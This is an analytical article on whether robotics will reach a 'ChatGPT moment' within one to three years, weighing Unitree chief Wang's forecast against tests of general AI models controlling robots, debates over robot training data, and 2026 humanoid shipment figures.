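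In the most striking result, a single model trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 152 of 160 attempts at eight tasks with real parts that it had not been trained on. The parts included a USB plug, mains plugs, meshing gears and three connectors from electric-car batteries. Factories want this sort of work done, but each trial began with the part already in the gripper, which always pointed straight down, and a person had first guided the arm to the hole by hand to provide its location.

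The largest position error in these tests was 3 mm, and the G1's hand position was still off by 5 mm after correction. A humanoid would need to position its hand more accurately before this kind of touch-based search could take over. A camera on the wrist might help, since an error of half a degree at 10 cm shifts a target by less than a millimetre. That camera would also need careful calibration. The AgiBot robot's left wrist camera was the worst aligned of those Lu and colleagues checked, at 10.6 mm and 1.7 degrees from the design.

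*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists four ways simulation differs from reality: real sensing is noisier, real motors behave less ideally, simulated contact physics is simplified, and real robots face situations that never came up in training. Simulators leave out some of the physics of soft materials and multiple contacts to limit computation, so they are least accurate in the part of the task that worries Wang.

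### Would better alignment be enough?

Wang overstated the importance of precision in a speech on 24 September. According to National Business Daily, he said that robots' work is off by a few millimetres and that whoever solves this will have "completely solved" the problem of robots. The common failures Dong and colleagues describe include large or irregular objects slipping out of the hand, and standing books falling over because the hand was too big or came in at a bad angle. More accurate positioning would not necessarily prevent either. Zhang Lihua, a Fudan University professor who founded a simulation software company, told a forum in July that several steps lie between recognising an object and completing a task, including predicting the physics, planning, real-time control and safety checks, Science and Technology Daily reported.

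*Beyond Binary* (2026) trained a robot in simulation to work by touch. In its peg-insertion tests, humans were clearly faster and more successful than the best robot model. *Beyond Binary* suggests that this is because people combine touch with reasoning about shapes and deliberate exploration, while the robot only reacts to contact. If that is right, some of the remaining problem lies in the model, and better AI could make up for imperfect hardware. This would support Wang's optimism about models such as GPT-6 Astra, but it would also mean that millimetre errors are only part of the difficulty.

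At Hongqiao, Wang said the alignment problem might be solved within one to two years, as the finance site JRJ also reported. In August he had said only that it would certainly be solved in the next few years. The insertion results make the shorter estimate believable for a fixed arm with a known socket. *ConCent* (2026) goes further. After training in a simulation built from one human demonstration, a robot picked up a block, lined it up and pushed it into a children's shape sorter. The robot succeeded 80% of the time, which matches the figure in Wang's threshold, but only for one toy that it had trained on.

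## Wang's case for a breakthrough within one to three years

Wang's forecast became much shorter in the autumn of 2026. In August, according to China News Service, he said the ChatGPT moment would take two to three years if progress was fast and five to ten if it was slow. By October, two to three years was his slow estimate. Between the two forecasts, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Unitree's engineers tried it on their robots.

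Wang argues that general AI models improve every month or two and can already handle a robot's planning and navigation. In Hangzhou, he called these solved "in a sense", GeekPark reports. He says the remaining difficulty is mainly sensor and motor error, which he sees as an engineering problem that people can solve soon. He therefore thinks one of the next models, perhaps GPT-7, may be good enough.

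If better models can make up for imperfect hardware, Unitree's robots could improve with every model that OpenAI or Google releases, and Unitree would not need a scientific breakthrough of its own.

### Painting and Go stones

In the first of Unitree's two Astra experiments, a robot painted a picture. Qiu reports that Unitree relied on prompts alone and wrote no complicated program for the task. The robot identified the palette, changed paints and washed its brushes by itself. In the second experiment, it recognised a Go board and placed stones on the correct points. Wang stressed that both involved "zero training", meaning Unitree had not trained the model for either task.

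Washing the brush is the most interesting step because the model had to infer that a dirty brush would spoil the next colour, then generate the arm movements to clean it. Until recently, an engineer would have had to program that step or train the robot to do it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a general model can turn a loose instruction into a sensible sequence of actions.

They are weaker evidence about precision. The lines on a standard Go board are about 22 mm apart, so a stone that lands within about 11 mm of its point is still closer to that point than to the next. The 7.3 mm error in the earlier cup example would be small enough on an open board but not on a crowded one, where the stones are about as wide as the gaps between the lines and would push each other out of place. Painting also tolerates some error, because the brush bends when the hand comes down a little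 too far.

None of the published accounts gives the number of attempts, the success rate or the time the robot took. They don't mention a test in an unfamiliar room, and neither task requires the robot to push hard against anything. Other people's experiments are more useful for those questions.

### Other tests of general models

Two months before Astra came out, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on a simulated robot arm in kitchen scenes. When a model chose each movement itself, it completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks.

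Astra did far better on simple jobs. Synced's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a test in which RoboCurve, a start-up that tests AI models on real robots, connected Astra to a pair of robot arms. At each step, Astra received three camera views and readings from the arms, then returned a position and angle for each gripper. Ordinary control software then moved the joints. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 of 20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

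Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20 attempts. It often found the piece, gripped the knob and carried it to the slot, but then failed to insert it, which is almost exactly the failure Wang describes.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared two ways of using Astra on a real two-armed robot. The robot had to pick the named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. When Astra wrote a control program in advance, the robot succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes. When Astra used live camera images to choose each movement as it went, the robot succeeded in 90%. The written program failed almost every time on awkward shapes such as clamps, because it had to be written to cover every case in advance.

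The best evidence of rapid progress comes from the robotics company XDOF. Its Ember-0 test gives a real two-armed robot 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks, which cover tool use, soft objects and delicate handling as well as grasping. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

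Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes closest to Wang's threshold because it uses new rooms and a Unitree G1, though the robot is simulated. Each model practised a task five times and kept only its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

| Test | Robot | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block into bowl | Real arms | GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 |
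| Named object into correct container | Real arms | GPT-6 Astra | 90% of 20 scenes |
| Puzzle piece into slot | Real arms | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 |
| Ember-0, 16 tasks | Real arms | GPT-6 Astra | 19.6% |
| Ember-0, 16 tasks | Real arms | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% |
| Ten household and industrial tasks | Simulated G1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 of 100 |

The last result is close to the 64% overall success rate that the easier version of Wang's threshold implies, but the model's success varied widely by task. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. Wang's threshold also does not allow for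 five practice runs.

Fitting the part onto the cart supports Wang's case because it is an assembly task. But the simulated hands probably avoided much of the sensor and motor error that a real G1 has, so the result is stronger evidence that the model could choose the right actions than that a real robot could carry them out.

Some of the most enthusiastic claims are hard to interpret. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (Xu Xin, 2026) reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics at Nvidia, wrote that switching his lab's robot software to Astra had pushed "all" its benchmarks to about 99% overnight. The same model scored 19.6% on Ember-0, so results depend heavily on the benchmark. Astra also briefly led the *RoboDojo* (2026) ranking, ahead of models built specially for robots. RoboDojo includes eight tasks with unfamiliar instructions, but the skills they require appear in the training data in other contexts,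 so they test generalization less than working in an unfamiliar kitchen would.

A real G1 has done something like that using HomeBody, a system built by researchers at Caltech and Stanford that gives Astra a lasting memory of a room and a library of movement skills. In Zhidongxi's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), the robot gathers bags of coffee on a kitchen counter and throws away a milk carton. In another video, it remembers which drawer holds medicine, opens it and hands the medicine over. The researchers did not train it for that kitchen. This is the nearest example so far to Wang's hope of a robot that tidies a room on request, but the article gives no success rate, and the team had sped up the video considerably.

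### How far the trend could go

If Ember-0 scores kept rising at the same pace, about 10.8 percentage points a month, they would pass 80% in early March 2027. At a quarter of that pace, they would pass it in early 2028, still within Wang's range. These projections are the strongest numerical support for his timetable.

The trend rests on only two scores, and the remaining tasks are probably harder. Ember-0 also repeats the same 16 tasks at six workstations, so a score of 80% would not mean 80% success in unfamiliar places. Still, the score doubled in two months, which makes it hard to call Wang's forecast of one to three years absurd.

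Speed is a bigger obstacle than these scores suggest. Williams (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. It is also too large to run on board a robot. In July, Berman and colleagues measured models producing 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second. Ma and colleagues' touch-based insertion model sent 15 a second, so a general model would have to be roughly 40 to 75 times faster to do the same job in the same way.

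A robot's slowness matters less when nothing else is moving. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, argue that a household robot could be five times slower than a person and still be useful if it worked while the owner was out. A robot could tidy a room by moving, stopping to look and moving again, but it can't do that when a plate is already slipping out of its hand.

### From mathematics to physical work

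Wang bases much of his case on what AI has done outside robotics. In Hangzhou he said AI had broken through the "tip of the pyramid" of human intelligence by solving leading mathematical problems, and that its ability to reverse-engineer software had removed software companies' protection from competitors. He thinks today's models are enough to transform the digital world even if they stop improving. He infers from this that AI will transform the physical world next.

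OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. The release did not mention robots, according to Silicon Valley 101's *Agent、机器人与制药，谁先被GPT-6 Astra改写？*, yet robotics researchers soon found that Astra could control them. General progress in AI can therefore carry over to robots even when a company does not advertise it.

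Williams connects Astra's robot skills with its spatial reasoning, which OpenAI had demonstrated through 3D models of a house and a car transmission, so mathematics itself is probably not what carried over. Xu Huazhe, a robotics researcher at Tsinghua University who tested Astra, also thinks the key is its understanding of three dimensions. He told Silicon Valley 101 that when the robot's arm hit a table, the model concluded that the table was high and that it should lift the hand further. Given a flower with a split stem, it pinched the two halves together before pushing them into a vase. Wang's argument depends on corrections like these, though Xu Huazhe praised Astra only for tasks in which the surroundings do not move.

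Less encouragingly, Berman and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason made little difference to most of their robot results and sometimes made them worse. If robot control depended mostly on reasoning, as many mathematical problems do, the extra time should have helped more. The models predate Astra, so the finding may already be out of date.

A different result from the same study supports Wang. The researchers gave the models a cursor to move over the camera image, which identified the object at each point and its distance. With the cursor, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ten manipulation tasks rose from 6% to 32%, though it still failed about two-thirds of the time. The model itself was unchanged but had better information about positions, which fits Wang's view that much of the difficulty lies in the connection between the model and the robot.

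The larger problem with the comparison is that robots can't get feedback as easily as software can. A computer can check a program or a formal proof automatically, so an AI can throw away a thousand bad attempts with little loss. Games can be just as convenient. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Those environments are turn-based, so they pause until the model chooses its next move. A real robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes, and its failed attempts take time and money.

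AI's success in mathematics and software is therefore a good reason to expect better planning, robot code and recovery from mistakes, but a much weaker reason to expect quick, reliable handling of objects. Wang could still be right about manipulation, though the robot tests above are better evidence for that than mathematical proofs are.

### The self-evolution system

Unitree hopes to get around the slow feedback by automating robot development. Its system, called Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution V1, uses AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) to do much of the work of a robotics engineer. China News Service and China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) describe the same sequence:

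1. **Set-up.** Unitree's staff give the agents rules and tools.
2. **Research.** The agents search for recent papers and open-source methods.
3. **Code.** They write software to control the robot.
4. **Simulation.** They run and train it on a simulated robot, where falls cost nothing.
5. **Real test.** They put the software on a physical robot.
6. **Score.** An AI model and human engineers judge the result together.
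7. **Feedback.** The score goes back to the agents, which revise the code and try again.

If the task is putting cups on a shelf, the first version might work in simulation but release the real cup too early. The score records the failure, and the agents might then add a check that the cup is resting on the shelf before the fingers open. This process mainly "evolves" the robot's software and skills. The general model that writes the code improves when its developer releases a new version.

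Wang expects the system to improve as models get stronger. A better model should find more relevant research, write code with fewer mistakes and judge results more accurately. He also expects scale to help. More robots in use would supply more real-world data, which would improve their skills and make them useful to more customers.

Parts of this already work elsewhere. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a study in which general models wrote control code for seven manipulation tasks. Having the models generate many solutions in parallel, debug them automatically and save useful functions made up for much of what they could not do unaided. Toropov's comparison suggests a limit, since the program Astra wrote in advance did much worse than Astra in direct control. A system that kept testing its code would probably discover problems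 like the clamps, but only one by one.

The loop could also stall at the scoring step. If a robot succeeds at a new skill in 100 of 1,000 attempts, a judge that recognises every success but also passes 5% of the failures would mark 145 attempts as good, and 45 of them, or 31%, would be failures. If the robot succeeded 80% of the time, only 10 of the 810 attempts marked as good, or about 1%, would be failures. Wrong scores therefore do the most damage to the skills the robot performs least reliably, which are the ones Unitree most needs. Human judges help, but they slow the process down.

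Simulation can also mislead the agents. If a simulated cup is less slippery than a real one, they may perfect a movement that fails on every real robot. Only physical tests can catch this, and they are slow. XDOF's six workstations run 480 attempts a day, or 80 each, which is enough to evaluate a finished model but very few for trial-and-error learning. More deployed robots would help only if they were doing relevant work, since a G1 that greets visitors collects almost no data on inserting plugs.

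Unitree has mostly explained the idea behind the system. Qiu points out that its training efficiency, skill transfer and success rate in real settings still need to be proved. Until Unitree publishes figures for these, self-evolution is a plausible way to speed up development but offers little evidence that a breakthrough is near.

### What Unitree would contribute

Unitree does some of the development itself. It has its own line of AI models for robots, called UnifoLM, and since last year it has been building a pre-trained model for whole-body movement. Qiu says the movement model lets engineers train different movements in batches instead of one at a time.

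Splitting the work with the makers of general models makes technical sense. One experimenter let Astra set the joint positions of a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, 50 times a second. Synced reports that the simulation had to pause for every reply, and that 250 calls to the model produced about five seconds of walking. Berman and colleagues found that no model could get a simulated G1 to stand up from the floor. A robot therefore still needs a fast controller for its body, which is Unitree's speciality. Its latest humanoid, the H2-X, runs for about eight hours on a charge, compared with about three for the H2. GeekPark describes a video in which it lifts a car and kicks a dent in a car door, neither of which needs delicate fingers.

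General models could therefore supply the understanding while Unitree supplies a strong, cheap body with good reflexes. Neither yet provides reliable hands. UnifoLM might fill that gap by learning contact skills for a general model to call on, but Wang's timetable depends more on general models improving enough to handle contact themselves.

OpenAI seems to be relying on general models too. In November it closed its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research divisions, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). That supports Wang's view of where robot intelligence will come from. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company will also make humanoids, so it could both compete with Unitree and supply the models for Unitree's robots.

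## The case that robot data and real-world feedback set the pace

Yao Maoqing, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot, thinks robots have to learn physical skills from physical experience and have far too little of it. If he is right, a better general model such as GPT-7 will not be enough to produce Wang's breakthrough. Yao made this argument on 19 July 2026 at a Shanghai forum that AgiBot hosted with Mifeng, a company that grew out of AgiBot and supplies robot training data. He is also Mifeng's chairman and chief executive, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that robots need more data.

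### Three walls

According to Dong Jing's report for Wallstreetcn, Yao said three "walls" separate today's demonstrations from robots that work on a large scale.

The *data wall* is the shortage of recordings of robots touching and moving things. Developers of language models can copy text from the web, but someone usually has to operate a robot by hand to record a useful movement. Yao said the data available for robots may be more than 10,000 times smaller than the training data of the leading language models, measured in either hours or tokens (the small units a model splits its data into).

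The *representation wall* is the lack of a common way to describe physical actions across different tasks, places and robots. For example, an arm with seven joints cannot simply replay a movement recorded on an arm with five. A common description would also lower the data wall, because companies could pool recordings from many kinds of robot.

The *closed-loop wall* is the slow and costly feedback from real attempts, since a single failure can break a part or the whole machine.

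Wang agrees that physical contact is the hard part, but he expects general models to learn most of the missing ability from broad training. Yao thinks robots will have to learn it through contact. Training on every repair manual may teach a model that a tight plug needs a wiggle, but not how hard to push.

### A hundred million hours

Yao defined the ChatGPT moment as the point when a robot understands open-ended instructions and does common tasks "out of the box". He said the industry might need about 100 million hours of data to reach it, enough to raise the basic success rate on common tasks to 70–80%. That is close to Wang's 80%, so the two seem to be describing roughly the same robot.

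If 10,000 robots each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 20 million hours a year and reach the target of 100 million in five years. With 25,000 robots it would take two. AgiBot alone had built 15,000 by the end of June, so labour is a bigger problem than the number of machines. If a person has to operate each robot, 100 million hours is about 50,000 years of full-time work. At an assumed $10 an hour, the operators would cost a billion dollars, which is a lot for a robotics start-up but not for a large technology company.

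Developers can also record people instead of robots. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a robot-control model from the electronics company Xiaomi, cameras recorded people doing tasks with handheld grippers in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites. This produced more than 100,000 hours of movements, which an AI model labelled in about two weeks. Xiaomi's engineers then adapted the model to robot bodies using more than 10,000 hours of data from real robots. The more gripper data they had used, the better the finished model did on real robots in unfamiliar rooms.

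Handheld recording doesn't require a robot, but it still takes a person's time. Recording people at jobs they would do anyway could avoid taking extra time. If 50,000 workers wore cameras for a year, they would produce all 100 million hours.

Dyna Robotics (2026), an American start-up, has gone furthest in this direction, training its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives its overall score on 14 tasks, after some further training on robots:

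| Hours of human video | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1 million | 53% |

Each tenfold increase added 11 percentage points on average. Two more would bring the total to 100 million hours and, if the trend held, raise the score to about 75%, in the middle of Yao's range. The match is partly luck, since there are only four measurements and the tasks are not the ones Yao had in mind. Some skills appear suddenly. DYNA-2's score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours of video, then reached 90% at a million.

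Video does not record force, which is a serious gap. Xu Danfei of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose team has collected about 20,000 hours of first-person recordings, told the Shanghai forum that the recordings capture skills remote-controlled robots tend to miss, such as kneading dough or opening a door with an elbow. But he said they cannot replace robot data, because people and robots differ in their joints, viewpoint and way of making contact with objects. Gloves with touch sensors can provide some of the missing information.

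Simulation could multiply the available real data. Nie Kaixuan, who runs the simulation company Songying, said on a July panel that one real scene could yield 100 or even 1,000 simulated versions, Yicai reported. If each version were as useful as a real recording, 100,000 to a million real hours would be enough. But the simulated versions would be less useful, because they would all repeat the simulator's errors.

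All this makes the figure of 100 million hours of *robot* data look too high, or at least too simple. Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of Daxiao Robotics, argues that the amount of data matters less than how much useful information it contains. Leiphone's *WAIC 2026 世界模型「六小龙」巅峰论坛，求解物理 AI 从「理解」到「执行」开悟时刻* (2026) reports that he gives the highest grade to data with touch, varied surroundings and recoveries from failure. An hour in which a robot drops a plug, finds it and tries again could be as useful as many hours of smooth grasping.

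### Old factory data

Xie Yipeng, Unitree's head of industrial solutions, told a seminar in September that much of the production data factories have recorded over decades does not fit AI training. Companies stored and linked their records differently in different periods, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's Xie Yipeng* (2026). Xie said the problem is worst in the oldest industries and those with the highest standards.

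A car plant might, for example, have twenty years of torque readings and inspection photographs but no record of how workers moved their hands to tighten each bolt. An AI model could learn to recognize a properly fitted bolt from that data, but not how to fit one.

Xie still thinks physical AI has a strong chance of emerging from factories, and he expects humanoid development to accelerate over the next two to three years. But he said Unitree will not handle project delivery, so its partners and customers would probably have to convert the old records or make new ones.

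### What other developers expect

Yao expects the ChatGPT moment in two years, depending mainly on data, so someone can believe data is short and still expect an early breakthrough. Five other speakers at the forum gave forecasts, most of them for later dates. The dates below are counted from July 2026.

| Speaker | Organisation | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao Maoqing | AgiBot and Mifeng | 2 years | July 2028 |
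| Zhao Zihao | Sunday Robotics | Within 3 years | By July 2029 |
| Zhang Zhengyou | Tencent Robotics X | 3–5 years | July 2029 to July 2031 |
| Ma Yecheng | Dyna Robotics | 4 years | July 2030 |
| Ren Zhiyi | Physical Intelligence | 4–5 years | July 2030 to July 2031 |
| Xu Danfei | Georgia Institute of Technology | 5 years | July 2031 |

Yao's and Zhao Zihao's forecasts fit within Wang's range of October 2027 to October 2029, and Zhang's overlaps with it by a few months. The comparison is rough because the speakers may not all have used Yao's definition. They also spoke before GPT-6 Astra came out. As late as August, Wang's own forecast was no more optimistic than theirs, so some of the present gap may come from Astra rather than from a lasting disagreement about data.

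On the same day as Yao's speech, six developers of world models held a round table at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to ifeng's headline, current models cannot support large-scale commercial use, and their overall ability will change fundamentally in 2028. The remark about 2028 came from one speaker, Zhu Zheng, chief scientist of the start-up GigaAI. According to Huxiu's transcript, he said only that world models "may" be very different by then. The year came from the host, who had asked the panel to imagine looking back from two years ahead.

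The judgement about commercial use has more support. Zhu said the limits of the models were the root cause of slow adoption, and that companies had tried many commercial uses before the technology was ready. Ren Guanghui, who works on AI at AgiBot, described video models that generate scenes in which an object sticks to a gripper that has not closed on it, or disappears from a box after being packed. A robot that used such a model to plan its actions would plan as if it were holding objects it had not picked up. Wang Hao of X Square Robot was about 90% confident that learning physics from video alone would prove a serious mistake, because it leaves out forces and touch. He also said developers needed to learn from large numbers of robots working in the real world.

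Two months after Astra's release, Chen Boyuan, co-founder of the world-model start-up Inverse Matrix, compared physics to a 100-kilometre race in which the industry had covered only five to ten kilometres, according to Yicai Global's *World Models Are Still Far From Industrial Use* (2026).

### Tidying homes the robot has never seen

The American company Physical Intelligence provided some of the best early evidence on what data robots need to learn from. In April 2025, its paper *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) described a VLA that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data. The team had only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks, from about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and pictures and text from the web.

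They tested the model in three real homes, where it put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. For more controlled comparisons they built mock rooms, removed one source of training data at a time and asked the robot to put away particular objects. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own summary, gives the success rates:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
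|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without other robots' data from many homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference with familiar kinds of objects but helped a lot with new ones, probably because it taught the model to recognise them. Data from other robots helped much more in both cases. This supports Yao's view that physical skill comes mainly from physical experience. It also shows that experience can carry over from one kind of robot to another, so the representation wall is not absolute.

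The experiment does not measure the full value of general knowledge, however, because even the version "without web data" started from a model already trained on images and language from the web. Black and colleagues removed only the web examples they had added during robot training.

Their other main result makes the 100-million-hour estimate look less certain. They trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from between 3 and 104 places, keeping the number of different examples the same. Performance generally improved with the number of places, and with 104 the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. Variety seems to have mattered a great deal, and a model that had also learned from other robots gained a lot from 400 well-chosen hours. But although the homes were new, the tests mostly used kinds of tidying tasks the robot had practised.

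### Unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places

A much larger test in autumn 2026 changed the tasks as well. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models on real robots at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Operators made up tasks with whatever objects were at hand. They ran two models one after the other without knowing which was which, and did this 5,699 times. Five of the models were VLAs, including π0.5. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, were general models without robot training.

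No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories, such as picking and placing or handling cloth. Across all models, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Even the rate on the easier tasks was far below the 64% overall rate that would satisfy the looser version of Wang's threshold.

Other recent tests support the same conclusion. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), which tests robots' common sense, no robot model exceeded 30% on any task without extra training. One of them, DreamZero, combines a world model with robot control. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) had reported that DreamZero could adapt to a new robot after only 30 minutes of data, so learning to use a new body is evidently easier than handling unexpected situations.

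Nguyen and colleagues also tested the five VLAs after training each one on 100 demonstrations of every task, recorded at the test site. π0.5 then succeeded in 84% of trials on a Franka, a common research arm, and 93.6% on a pair of small arms called YAM. It had ranked last of the five on the Franka in the test with unfamiliar tasks. The two tests used different tasks and different versions of the model, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that relevant demonstrations produce success rates that general training has not yet reached.

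On Unitree's own G1, the five models failed all 625 attempts after the same amount of practice. Each model made 25 attempts at each of five tasks, including folding a towel, hanging up keys and loading a washing machine. On average, the models met only 13.3% to 23.2% of the criteria for partial progress.

Yao could explain this by arguing that a humanoid needs far more data than a fixed arm because it has to balance and coordinate its whole body. Wang could blame poor alignment between the model and the G1. The test can't separate the two explanations, but under either one the result counts against a forecast that any Unitree robot might tidy an unfamiliar room in 2027.

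### How far general models and self-collected data could help

The same test also provides the strongest evidence against Yao's argument. In 901 direct comparisons between a general model and a VLA, the general model made more progress in 394 and the VLA in 265, with the rest tied. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead of their VLA opponents by 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points of progress, while Grok 4.7 was 7.5 points behind. If physical skill came only from robot data, the VLAs, which are trained on it, should have won easily.

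This shows that general knowledge can make up for the limited robot data available today. It does not refute Yao's estimate, because the VLAs had learned from far less than 100 million hours. Developers can also reduce what a general model has to learn by giving it a fixed set of simple movements to choose from. *MotorMind* (2026) describes one such system, which needs no robot data for the task. Unitree's painting and Go experiments with Astra rely on the same idea.

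Speed remains a problem. In *MESA* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol controlled a simulated two-armed robot without training for the test, but it typically needed 13 seconds of computing for each second of robot movement.

It is less clear whether larger models will also be better at physical work. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) compared 12 robot models and found that larger ones did not consistently score higher on new tasks. Xiaomi's engineers found that size helped, but they compared versions of one model trained in the same way. Both results could hold if good training data matters more than size, but size helps once the data is good enough.

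Robot training may also come to depend less on demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported the first signs that a robot model could recombine skills from different tasks to solve new problems. According to The Decoder, the model folded T-shirts with an industrial robot at an 80% success rate, although nobody had recorded folding data on that robot. A person can teach π0.7 a new task by talking it through the steps, which is quicker than guiding the arms by hand.

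Unitree hopes its robots will eventually collect much of their own data as part of its self-evolution system. It has built up to 20,000 G1s. If 20,000 robots each recorded 2,000 useful hours a year, they would collect 100 million hours in two and a half years. A company without robots cannot easily copy this advantage, which fits Wang Hao's argument that whoever puts many robots to work first will improve fastest.

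But that calculation depends mostly on what counts as "useful", and many of these robots only greet visitors or perform. AgiBot's 99.99% success rate on one production line shows that robots can already do some narrow jobs well enough to work all day, though thousands of hours of the same movement add little variety to the data. The most valuable data would come from robots attempting many different tasks in ordinary homes and businesses. Few customers would let robots practise there without being paid, given the success rates Nguyen and colleagues measured.

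## What buyers pay for, and how reliable and cheap a robot must be

A robot that only just met Wang's threshold would still fail about one task in five, even in the places where it worked well. Some people would accept that at home, where a mostly tidy room is an improvement even with a few toys left on the floor, but a factory that had to rescue one part in five would switch the robot off. Few buyers have had to make this choice so far, because most want humanoids for something other than physical work.

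### Who buys humanoids now

The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. According to IThome's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), 69% of them went to research and education, performances and displays, or government centres that record training data for robots, down from 83.8% in 2025.

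A rival firm, Counterpoint Research (2026), counted more than 22,000 robots. The table gives its breakdown, with the more exact factory and warehouse shares that the technology news site TMTPost published in November. The last column multiplies each share by 22,000.

| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, data production and research | Over 60% | Over 13,200 |
| Service and guidance | About 19% | 4,200 |
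| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

About 3,900 robots therefore went to factories and warehouses, and probably fewer work regular shifts. TMTPost reports that many of the humanoids shipped greet visitors in showrooms or appear at events, and only a minority are assigned to a workstation. IDC likewise found that industrial use in 2025 was mainly demonstration lines and trials. That year, factories spent about 3.6 billion yuan on AI-equipped industrial robots such as arms, compared with 2.1 billion on humanoids and similar new designs.

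Some of the demand is circular, since data-collection centres buy robots to record data for training other robots. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, found in *具身智能训练场研究报告（2026年）* (2026) that these centres had no sustainable business model yet. Selling the data brings in money fastest but hardly covers the investment, according to TMTPost's summary of the study. If public funding slowed, this group of customers could shrink quickly.

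Counterpoint places Unitree's main strength in research and education. A laboratory that buys a G1 to study walking does not need it to complete 99% of its tasks, and may want to find out why it fails. Unitree also relies on buyers outside China. Sales abroad brought in 732 million yuan in 2025, or 43.65% of its main-business revenue, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*.

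### Why the counts differ

At least five organisations, including IDC and Counterpoint, counted shipments for the same six months. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Two Chinese industry bodies gave much higher figures for China alone. One claimed more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the other more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

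| Counted by | All makers | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | |

IDC's figure for AgiBot comes from Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The totals in the first two rows differ by 2,900 robots, and AgiBot and Unitree account for about 2,400 of that difference. IDC's total is higher than Counterpoint's even though IDC counts fewer AgiBot robots, so IDC must include about 4,000 more robots from other makers than Counterpoint does.

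Shipment counts differ partly because analysts and companies define a humanoid differently. IDC and Counterpoint include robots with arms on a wheeled base, while Unitree excludes them from the count in its prospectus. Definitions of a shipment also vary. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China covers only sales to outside customers and excludes prototypes, trial units and robots that makers use themselves, according to a news item from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). A company that builds 1,000 robots and keeps 300 to collect data could appear as 1,000 in one count and 700 in another.

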